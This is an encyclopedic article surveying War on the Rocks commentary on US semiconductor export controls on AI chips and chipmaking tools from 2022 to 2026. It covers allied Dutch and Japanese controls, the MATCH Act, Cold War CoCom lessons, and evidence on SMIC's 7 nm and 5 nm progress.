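# War on the Rocks on Semiconductor Export Controls and AI Compute

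## The publication, the chip controls and the reasoning behind them

War on the Rocks is an American online publication on strategy, defense and foreign affairs. Ryan Evans, a former civil servant in the Defense Department, founded it in 2013. Most of its articles come from outside specialists: military officers, diplomats, officials, and academics who study war. Since October 2022, a number of them have debated US export controls on semiconductors there. Export controls are government rules that ban, or require a license for, selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The disputed controls restrict sales to China of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make those chips.

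War on the Rocks articles are arguments by individuals. The editors write on their *About* page that they "do not impose conclusions" on authors, and their *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting* rule out journalistic reporting. They look for experience (military service, a government career, peer-reviewed research) and turn down about 95 percent of pitches. They often send drafts to expert reviewers and want unsolicited commentary to run between 800 and 2,500 words. They also tell writers, "Don't just describe, prescribe." So a typical piece is a short case for a policy with links to its evidence, and its factual claims need checking elsewhere. The editors say their readers range from ordinary soldiers and graduate students to admirals and cabinet secretaries.

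In June 2025 the publication added Cogs of War, a section on defense technology and the defense industry. In *Introducing Cogs of War*, Evans (2025) named Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, as the partner paying for it and wrote that War on the Rocks keeps final editorial control. The *Writer portal* now directs pitches on technology, industrial policy and finance to Cogs of War and pitches on strategy and foreign affairs to the main site, so a pitch on chip controls could go to either.

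### Why AI needs advanced chips, and who makes them

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers. Nearly all of that work is simple arithmetic that can run in parallel, which suits a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once. Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI systems. One chip supplies far too little of it, so developers link thousands together in data centers, where the speed at which chips pass data to each other matters almost as much as the speed of each chip.

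Newer chips have more and smaller transistors, so they do more work for the same electricity. The industry calls each manufacturing generation a node and names it in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. A country limited to older chips can still buy more of them, but they need more power, space and wiring to do the same work.

No country makes AI chips alone. Two American firms, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the leading ones, and chip designers everywhere rely on software from three companies based mainly in the United States. The factories, or "fabs", are mostly outside the United States. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced processors for other firms, while Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea lead in memory. SMIC is China's most advanced processor maker.

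The fabs in turn depend on toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The best-known tools are for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines for the most advanced kind, extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV). The older kind, deep ultraviolet (DUV), can print finer patterns than it was built for if the fab exposes the same layer several times. This technique, called multi-patterning, costs more and causes more defects, which lowers the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). A chokepoint is a step, like EUV, that one or a few suppliers dominate and that buyers cannot quickly replace.

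### The October 2022 controls

In September 2022, news broke that the Commerce Department had blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that Chinese chip designers had struggled because customers preferred Nvidia, so the ban would send those customers' money to Chinese designers and help them catch up. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accepted this reasoning in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). But he argued that the much wider rules the department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 7 October answered the objection, because they also targeted each stage at which a Chinese substitute might appear.

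Under the rules, as Allen describes them, a chip needed a license if it performed at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition exempted the chips in game consoles, which are fast but work alone. In practice the license requirement was a ban, since officials would review applications under a "presumption of denial". The ban covered every buyer in China, even an American company with a data center there.

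A Chinese firm could still design a chip and have a fab in Taiwan make it. The bureau used the foreign direct product rule to close that route. The rule extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Every advanced fab uses American tools, so the rule reached all of them. A fab that took a forbidden order risked losing its supply of equipment.

To keep China from making the chips itself, the bureau required licenses, again with a presumption of denial, for tools that make logic chips (the ones that calculate) at roughly 16 nm or below. It set similar thresholds for memory chips, at 18 nm for short-term memory and 128 layers for long-term storage. Chinese fabs already past those thresholds lost access to a much wider range of supplies. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, noted that American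 firms could not ship such fabs even pencils. Her War on the Rocks article, *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply*, came out within months of the rules. The bureau also restricted the parts China would need to build its own chipmaking tools.

The last layer of the rules prohibited Americans from working in key parts of China's chip sector. Kilcrease thought this would deprive China of the expertise to copy what it could no longer buy. The ban also had a more immediate effect, because advanced tools need constant attention from the maker's own engineers. Allen thought some Chinese fabs might slow down or stop without them.

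### From a sliding scale to a freeze

The United States had long refused to sell China anything for military use. For commercial technology, it had followed what Kilcrease calls a sliding scale. Officials accepted that China would advance and issued licenses to keep it about two generations behind, so the limit moved with the frontier. The October 2022 controls replaced this with fixed thresholds, such as 14 nm for logic chips.

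Suppose the world's best fabs go from 5 nm to 3 nm and then to 2 nm. Under a sliding scale, China might be allowed to buy tools for 10 nm, then 7 nm, then 5 nm. Under a freeze, the limit stays at 14 nm and the gap widens with each new generation. Allen expected the AI chip thresholds, which the administration meant to hold constant, to have the same effect. A CNAS (2023) commentary described the new aim as keeping "as large a lead as possible".

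"Freeze" slightly understates the effect of the rules on SMIC. The company had reached mass production at 14 nm that same year, eight years after the American chipmaker Intel, so the threshold was set at a level China had already reached. Allen therefore described an attempt to push Chinese capability below its existing level. Kilcrease mentioned reports that China had already passed the threshold.

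Kilcrease and Allen both saw that the change would reduce American leverage, because a threat to cut off supplies works only while the supplies still flow. Kilcrease described the policy as a bet that damaging China's capabilities now was worth more than keeping that leverage for later. Some critics said Washington was using its power too early. Allen replied that it was using some of that power to protect the rest, and pointed to the $52.7 billion that Congress had just committed to the American chip industry.

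### The argument as premises

The strategic case behind the controls runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI has military value. A later Commerce Department rule, which FR Tracker reproduces, lists electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and mass surveillance among the uses. It cites a US intelligence assessment from 2024 that China is pursuing AI for surveillance and for "intelligent weapons platforms".
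2. AI of this kind takes large amounts of compute. This is why the 2022 test singled out chips built to work together in data centers.
3. Compute depends on chokepoints that the United States and its allies hold. Allen counts four in which America is dominant: AI chip designs, design software, chipmaking tools, and the components of those tools. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron hold others.
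4. Nobody outside China can reliably tell its civilian users from its military ones. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to put the best commercial technology at the armed forces' disposal.
5. So controls that target only the military will leak, and the United States has to restrict whole sectors.

The argument depends largely on the claim that American officials can't reliably identify military buyers. If they could, they could keep blocking those buyers and sell to everyone else. Allen's main evidence is a failed attempt to do this. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds military supercomputers. The university got them through shell companies and used them in its next machines. A later case also supports the claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's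 *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the American chip design software firm Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to the same university between 2015 and 2021.

Kilcrease writes that the controls rest on the "enabling effects" of chips and AI for China's military and surveillance, not on direct links to them. The argument therefore holds even if some Chinese AI companies don't work for the army. She adds that this reasoning commits Washington to treating the advance of whole commercial industries in China as a security risk in itself. The same logic could extend to biotechnology or quantum computing, though she doubts the controls would work as well there because the capabilities are more spread out.

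### US policy from 2023 to 2026

Nvidia first responded by cutting the data exchange speed of its two controlled chips, the A100 and H100, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the bureau closed this gap with new measures of a chip's total performance and of its performance relative to its size. It also began requiring licenses worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies headquartered in China. In a War on the Rocks round-up that month, *In Brief* (2023), Kilcrease read the update as confirming the freeze and credited Washington with bringing Dutch and Japanese tool controls into line. The CNAS commentary noted a remaining problem, which was that Chinese firms could still rent computing power in the cloud.

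Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. It has less processing power than the H100 but fast memory, which suits it to running trained AI models. In December 2024 the bureau restricted sales of that kind of memory to all of China. The same package restricted more chipmaking tools and added 140 companies, some of them in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, to the Entity List, the government's blacklist. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, also from CSIS, found these moves broadly consistent with the aims of the 2022 controls.

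The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system. It exempted the United States and 18 partners, gave most other countries an allowance of computing power, and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. Exporters had 120 days to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

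Policy under Trump then moved in both directions. The administration halted H20 sales in April 2025. Three months later it reversed itself, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It granted the licenses in August, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that this arrangement might violate the Constitution's ban on export taxes and a statute that bars the bureau from charging for licenses. In July the bureau had also lifted a new license requirement on chip design software, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Former officials objected that Washington was now trading security decisions for commercial concessions, which it had previously refused to do.

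A larger change came on 15 January 2026. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the seller has to certify several things:

- exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
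- shipments to China and Macau will come to no more than half of the volume shipped to American users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The H200 is a stronger chip than the H100, which the bureau banned in 2022. The threshold for AI chips is therefore no longer frozen, and the policy looks closer to the old sliding scale. The rule did not change the limits on chipmaking tools. It also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia faces a stricter test than its one in Shanghai. The bureau addressed Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries again in guidance it issued in May 2026.

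Few H200s shipped at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress on 14 July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also requires import licenses, and James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. In November, three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had been pressing staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

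That same month the administration tightened the rules on rented compute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had called the cloud a "path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents compute to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

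The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of just under 21,000 units per chip. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

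The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users there. It formally repeals most of the AI diffusion rule, which had remained in the regulations for 18 months after the administration dropped it. The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

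## Whether the controls need the Netherlands and Japan

Washington imposed the October 2022 controls without any other government's agreement. It could act alone because every advanced Chinese fab used American tools. But those fabs also used Dutch and Japanese tools, which The Hague and Tokyo were still mostly free to let their companies sell. Emily Kilcrease's War on the Rocks article of January 2023 argued that the controls would lose their effect unless those governments joined. Her argument goes like this:

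1. American firms dominate chipmaking tools and the design of AI chips, so the United States can do serious damage alone at first.
2. Chokepoints weaken with time, and China may eventually build its own substitutes.
3. Foreign firms have a commercial reason to sell China what American firms no longer may, which Kilcrease calls backfilling.
4. A lasting effect therefore requires similar controls from the other main producers: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

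Kilcrease says little about how backfilling would work, but CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains the economics. American firms are the dominant or only suppliers of several types of tool, such as those that deposit or etch thin layers of material. A Dutch or Japanese firm that wanted to compete would have had to spend billions of dollars on research to win a small, unprofitable share of the market. Once the Americans had to leave China, a newcomer could have the Chinese market to itself, and the sales might pay for the research. It could then challenge the Americans elsewhere.

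CSIS guessed that China would need decades to replace the American tools alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. A year or two looks too short, given how hard CSIS says these machines are to develop.

The problem is different for lithography, where Dutch and Japanese companies made more than 99 percent of the world's main machines in 2019. They had little American business to take over, but Washington needed them to withhold their own products.

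### Why the allies hesitated

Kilcrease did not think the allies were naive about China. European opinion was hardening, partly because of Beijing's support for Russia. But the allies worried that Washington might go on to treat quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy the way it had treated chips, which would mean a broad technological break with China that no ally had agreed to.

The allies also had narrower legal powers. Kilcrease wrote that most of them could control only the goods that multilateral export control groups had agreed on. The most relevant group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and adding an item to its list takes consensus and up to three years. Governments also had "catch-all" powers over goods that might go into weapons of mass destruction. They had stretched these powers when Russia invaded Ukraine, but would do so again only if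 they saw competition with China as equally urgent.

Chinese retaliation was another worry. China had responded to the October rules with little more than a complaint at the World Trade Organization, but it had treated smaller economies more harshly in past disputes. Many allies also resented the foreign direct product rule. Washington had previously used such rules against only one Chinese company, Huawei, but now applied them to whole sectors.

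### Kilcrease's remedies

Kilcrease wanted each country to control the technologies that its own companies dominate and that China most depends on, rather than copy the American rules. She made an exception for tools available only from American suppliers. For those, she wanted Japan and the Netherlands to adopt controls identical to the American ones, so that their companies could not replace the lost American sales. Otherwise, she thought Washington should accept whatever restrictions it could get. A deal that restricted more advanced tools but let the allies keep shipping items as basic as pencils to Chinese fabs would still be "a clear win".

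Kilcrease wanted Washington to exempt countries from the extraterritorial rules if they adopted similar controls. The model was the 2022 controls on Russia, under which the United States exempted 37 countries once they committed to equivalent steps. Kilcrease also wanted Washington to say which other technologies it might restrict, and to support any country that China punished for joining.

Kilcrease's last remedy was to give foreign-owned factories in China licenses of at least five years, with a clear commitment about what would follow. SK hynix had warned that the rules could force it to close some operations in China. The Commerce Department had given South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorizations, which are of little use for investments planned over five to ten years.

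### The deal and the dates

The United States reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan in late January 2023. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since details were still open. The governments published no text, probably to avoid provoking China. According to CSIS's sources, the two allies agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and to prevent their companies from replacing the American tools that China could no longer buy.

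The rules themselves came later:

| In force | Who | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | Licenses for 23 types of chipmaking tool |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Licenses for the more precise DUV machines and some other tools |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Licenses for more DUV machines |
| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Licenses for more deposition tools, for inspection and measuring tools, and for some lithography software |
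| 15 November 2025 | European Union | The more precise DUV machines join the EU-wide control list |

The first Dutch controls took effect on 1 September 2023, according to the order itself, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the official Dutch gazette, Staatscourant. Fortune's *US widens chip controls leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) instead gives January 2024, and an interviewer for War on the Rocks has put both the Dutch and Japanese controls in early 2023. The January date may come from ASML's statement that it would keep exporting until the end of 2023, which OSW, a Warsaw research institute, mentions in *The European front of the war over microchips*.

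Chinese buyers used the seven months between the deal and the Dutch rule to stock up. OSW reports that China's imports of Dutch chipmaking equipment between January and July 2023 were 64.8 percent higher than a year earlier. The increase was mostly stockpiling rather than backfilling, but it also weakened the controls.

The Dutch order defines a controlled DUV machine by two numbers. One is its resolution, roughly the finest detail it can print in a single exposure. The formula is 0.25 times the wavelength of the light, divided by the lens's numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light it can focus). The best DUV machines use 193 nm light. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35 and gives a resolution of 36 nm, meeting the order's criterion of 45 nm or less. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 has a resolution of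 52 nm, so it needs no license.

The second number is overlay, which measures how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern on top of an earlier one. Multi-patterning depends on this accuracy. The 2023 order applied only to machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better, so one of ASML's immersion models could still be sold freely. By April 2025, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), the list extended to 2.4 nm. It also included equipment that makes a controlled machine process at least 1 percent more wafers an hour.

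However, the Dutch rules require a license for exports rather than banning them. The government reviews applications case by case, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The rules don't name any country. In 2023 the government expected about 20 applications a year.

### How Kilcrease's argument held up

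Kilcrease was too pessimistic about the law. The Netherlands used an article of the EU's export regulation that lets a member state control extra goods for public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* concludes that a lack of legal powers cannot by itself explain why allied rules are looser. Governments also have to be willing to act and able to enforce what they adopt. But the allies have no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and the Netherlands can blacklist particular companies only through its sanctions powers.

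Her warning about retaliation was more accurate, though China's response was fairly mild. China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. OSW puts China's share of world trade at about 80 percent for gallium and 60 percent for germanium. Kilcrease had advised seeking the whole European Union's support for the Dutch controls, to make retaliation riskier. Instead, the Dutch negotiated without any EU institution, which annoyed Belgium and others. The EU adopted part of the Dutch list in November 2025, but the less precise immersion machines remain under national rules only, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) shows.

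In *Choking on Export Controls?*, a July interview with War on the Rocks, Kilcrease (2025) called the alignment a political success. Three governments had imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the multilateral groups, to deal with a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations, a clear security argument, and goodwill from cooperation against Russia. But she called the agreement "a single tactical victory". Japan and the Netherlands had never matched every American rule, and they still let their citizens work in advanced Chinese fabs.

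But a former Biden administration official told the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", with American extraterritorial powers as "hammers in the background". This is one anonymous recollection, and pressure and goodwill can work together. If it is right, though, the powers that Kilcrease wanted to waive helped bring about the deal she wanted. Her proposed exemption also depends on a threat, since a country gains from an exemption only if the rule would otherwise apply to it.

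### Older DUV machines and servicing

The allied controls still have two gaps in late 2026. Chinese companies can buy some immersion DUV machines, and Dutch and Japanese engineers can maintain tools that their employers can no longer sell. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service tools in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may.

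Servicing is arguably the more important gap. A sales ban affects only future purchases, while a servicing ban would also affect the machines China stockpiled in 2023. Washington was pressing the Dutch on servicing in April 2024. But ASML sells its machines with maintenance and software updates included, so ending that support would break its contracts. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers have upgraded older ASML machines to make 7 nm chips.

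Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close both gaps. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The legal basis would be the American technology, software or parts inside the machines.

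The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says looser allied rules have led allied companies to sell tools in place of American ones. This is Kilcrease's third premise stated as fact, and the office has an interest in it because Ricketts is one of the bill's sponsors. Sponsors later narrowed the bill, but according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* it kept a China-wide restriction on ASML's immersion machines.

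The Dutch reaction has been angry. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to*). ASML's finance chief argues that the bill would push Chinese toolmakers to develop faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but Kilcrease already accepts in the second premise that chokepoints weaken.

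葉 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, that by early December Congress was trying to attach the bill to the annual defense act and pass it before the holidays. 葉 writes that China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales, and also cites a JPMorgan estimate that the restrictions could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

In 2023 Kilcrease described almost exactly this outcome as the worst case, in which Washington fails to get agreement on wider controls and extends its own law to foreign tools instead. The bill leaves room for diplomacy by allowing a waiver if talks need more time. Still, CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the bill's premise that Washington can align its allies' rules "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

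### The Cold War precedent

The United States has tried to run export controls with its allies before, through CoCom, a committee that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom began in 1949 as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" among the United States, most of its NATO allies and, later, Japan, and it closed in 1994. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw three lessons from it in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an academic article in the *Texas National Security Review*.

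Lists of controlled goods grow because military and civilian technology overlap, presidents use controls to punish unrelated behavior, and politicians compete to look tough. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. As the list grows, enforcement gets harder and allies lose patience. The MATCH Act fits this pattern fairly well. It gained support in November 2026 after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, even though Nvidia doesn't make lithography machines.

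Another lesson is that the target country gets much of the technology despite the controls. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal it. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade. Lind and Mastanduno blame the remaining Soviet lag mainly on central planning, which gave factory managers quotas to meet and little reason to try anything new. Chinese firms, by contrast, face real competition and are much better at absorbing what they obtain.

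The third is that controls divide allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington imposed sanctions and extended them to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and honor their contracts.

The Toshiba–Kongsberg case shows how cooperation can break down when sellers stop believing that others are holding back. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines. Investigators traced them to computer-controlled milling machines that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, had sold in violation of CoCom rules. A shipyard in Leningrad had used the machines to make quieter propellers, and NATO could no longer track the submarines that carried them. Toshiba had at first refused to sell, but changed its mind when it learned that French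 firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government later said that the French machines were only slightly above the limit and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that cooperation is harder now than it was under CoCom. The Soviet Union threatened most CoCom members directly, and trade with it and its Warsaw Pact allies made up at most a tenth of their total trade. China is no direct military threat to the Netherlands, and it is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions also applied to every member at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with each government separately, which gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Lind and Mastanduno therefore oppose a formal successor to CoCom. They think it would force countries to choose sides, and that some would refuse.

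The analogy is weaker for lithography than for most other goods. Toshiba had a French competitor, but ASML has none in EUV and is by far the largest supplier of immersion DUV machines. Much of the article's evidence of present-day smuggling concerns chips, which can fit in a shoebox, while a lithography machine is enormous and needs its maker's engineers. ASML's servicing work in China also breaks no Dutch rule, so it reflects a disagreement between governments rather than cheating like Toshiba's.

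CoCom's record is also better than the three lessons suggest. The article reports that it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the list was short, which supports Kilcrease's advice to concentrate on a few chokepoints. The article also cites a 1978 estimate, by the Pentagon official who had run the controls, that they contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. That is some evidence in favor of controls when the aim is to keep a lead, as it was in October 2022.

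As the United States asked for more exceptions to CoCom's controls, other members did the same. In the 1970s, for example, the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. In January 2026 Washington adopted case-by-case review for H200 sales to China, and less than three months later members of Congress introduced a bill to make the allies tighten their rules on tools. The Dutch can reply that they, too, already review DUV machines case by case.

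## Whether the controls are slowing China's chips and AI

People who disagree about whether the controls work often agree on the facts but differ over what the controls are for. One aim is to stop China's chipmaking at a fixed level, such as 14 nm. A harsher aim, which Gregory Allen saw in the October 2022 rules, is to push China back below the level it had already reached. The most modest aim is to slow China's progress and make it more expensive.

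In 2023 SMIC was making 7 nm chips, so the controls had failed at both of their first two aims. Whether they achieved the third depends on how many chips SMIC could make, what the chips cost, and how far SMIC would have got without the controls. Nobody can observe the last of these. The third aim is the most realistic, but also the easiest to claim success for, because supporters can describe almost any Chinese advance as delayed.

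### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Analysts who took it apart found a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Many people in Washington concluded that the controls weren't working. *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* (Megan Hogan, 2023), a War on the Rocks article, argued that the controls were working.

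Hogan uses the third yardstick, how far the controls impede Chinese progress. She points out that SMIC's 7 nm chips predate the controls. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyzes chips, had reported in July 2022 that SMIC had been able to make them since 2021. SMIC could not buy EUV machines, but it could make 7 nm chips using DUV machines and multi-patterning. Dutch and Japanese companies could still legally sell it DUV machines for this until mid-2023.

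She also doubted that SMIC could make many of the chips. The phone sold out almost at once, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought some units might contain processors that TSMC had made before the controls. Estimates of SMIC's yield ranged from below 50 percent to somewhat above it, compared with an industry norm of at least 90 percent.

Suppose a wafer holds 60 chips. At a 90 percent yield 54 of them work, and at 50 percent only 30 do. If the wafer costs the same to process either way, each working chip costs 54/30, or 1.8, times as much at the lower yield. The actual difference is larger because multi-patterning also makes the wafer more expensive.

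Hogan called SMIC's "minimal improvement" in yield a win for the United States. But she had no earlier yield to compare it with, so the low figure shows that SMIC was struggling, but not that the controls were the cause. A phone can also sell out because demand is high. Her point about dates is stronger, though it mostly explains why a 14 nm limit could never have held.

Hogan was more worried about older chips, of 28 nm or larger, which are used in products from dishwashers to weapons. China was forecast to add nearly as much capacity for 50–180 nm chips over three to five years as the rest of the world. She feared that it would sell them below cost and drive out foreign producers, as it had with solar panels. This business is growing. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution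 accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The company credited unexpectedly strong demand for power, controller and specialty memory chips, which mostly don't need advanced nodes.

Hogan also warned that American firms could lose sales. The further the controls extend from the cutting edge, the more easily China can buy from other suppliers, and other markets are unlikely to replace Chinese demand. So far, though, toolmakers' sales to China have risen. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) reports that Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest American and allied suppliers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Some of that was probably stockpiling, so the losses may come later.

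She also thought the controls were "supercharging" China's drive for self-reliance. David Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, told a Senate committee that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable controls to provoke it. This shows that Beijing's ambition doesn't depend on the controls, but they could still add to it, for example by sending Nvidia's former customers to Huawei.

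### From 7 nm toward 5 nm

In December 2023 Hogan wrote that it would be "far more alarming" if SMIC were pursuing 5 nm production, which it now is. SMIC's most advanced process in a product on sale is N+3, which Huawei uses for the Kirin 9030 processor in its Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology that is still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

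The research firm SemiAnalysis took the same processor apart. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report a density of 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a late version of its 7 nm technology. They think SMIC's next process could reach about 138 million, matching TSMC's 5 nm, but that this step would take longer and cost more than the last one.

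SMIC gets this density through extreme multi-patterning. The fins that form the transistors are 32 nm apart, much closer than a DUV machine can print them in one exposure. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart, then coats both sides of each line and removes the original, which leaves twice as many lines, 64 nm apart. Repeating the process brings them to 32 nm. Tom's Hardware warns that with so many steps, yield in the chip's wiring can collapse once alignment errors pass a certain point.

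The processor is inefficient despite its high density. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20 percent faster than Huawei's main core at whole-number arithmetic and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in an April 2026 report that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20 percent. The Asia Society has published the same cost estimate, with yields about a third of TSMC's. If the extra cost applies to each wafer, a working chip from SMIC at a 20 percent yield would cost about six and a half times as much as one from TSMC at a 90 percent yield. At a third of TSMC's yield, it would cost a little over four times as much. These are outside estimates for a process that SMIC is still developing.

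It is harder to judge how many chips China can make. ASML shipped 129 immersion DUV machines in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that about 90 went to China. Each machine could expose a wafer 2.4 million times a year if it ran non-stop. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a DUV machine has to repeat about a dozen of them two to four times. Even so, the institute calculates that the machines China bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm wafers. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million AI processor dies, the pieces of silicon cut from the wafers. With 12 working dies per wafer, that would take only about 133,000 wafers.

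But Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity the most immediate limit on China's attempt to replace Nvidia. The two accounts are compatible if most of the machines are in fabs that make older chips, which seems likely. A fab also needs many tools besides lithography machines, and an AI chip needs fast memory and advanced packaging. The Asia Society says Chinese firms can't supply enough of either. The shortage of fab capacity may ease, since Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license N+3 to another manufacturer, Hua Hong.

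SMIC's timeline is perhaps the best evidence of a slowdown. According to TechInsights, it went from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, faster than TSMC or Samsung. But more than four years after reaching 7 nm, it was selling an improved version of the same technology. The main reason is its lack of EUV machines, which the Dutch government has kept from China since 2019. Much of the success that supporters credit to the October 2022 controls may therefore be due to that earlier ban.

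### Why an EUV machine is hard to copy

That ban would matter less if China could copy ASML's EUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built an EUV prototype. According to other press accounts, former ASML engineers had helped by taking older machines apart. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published any evidence.

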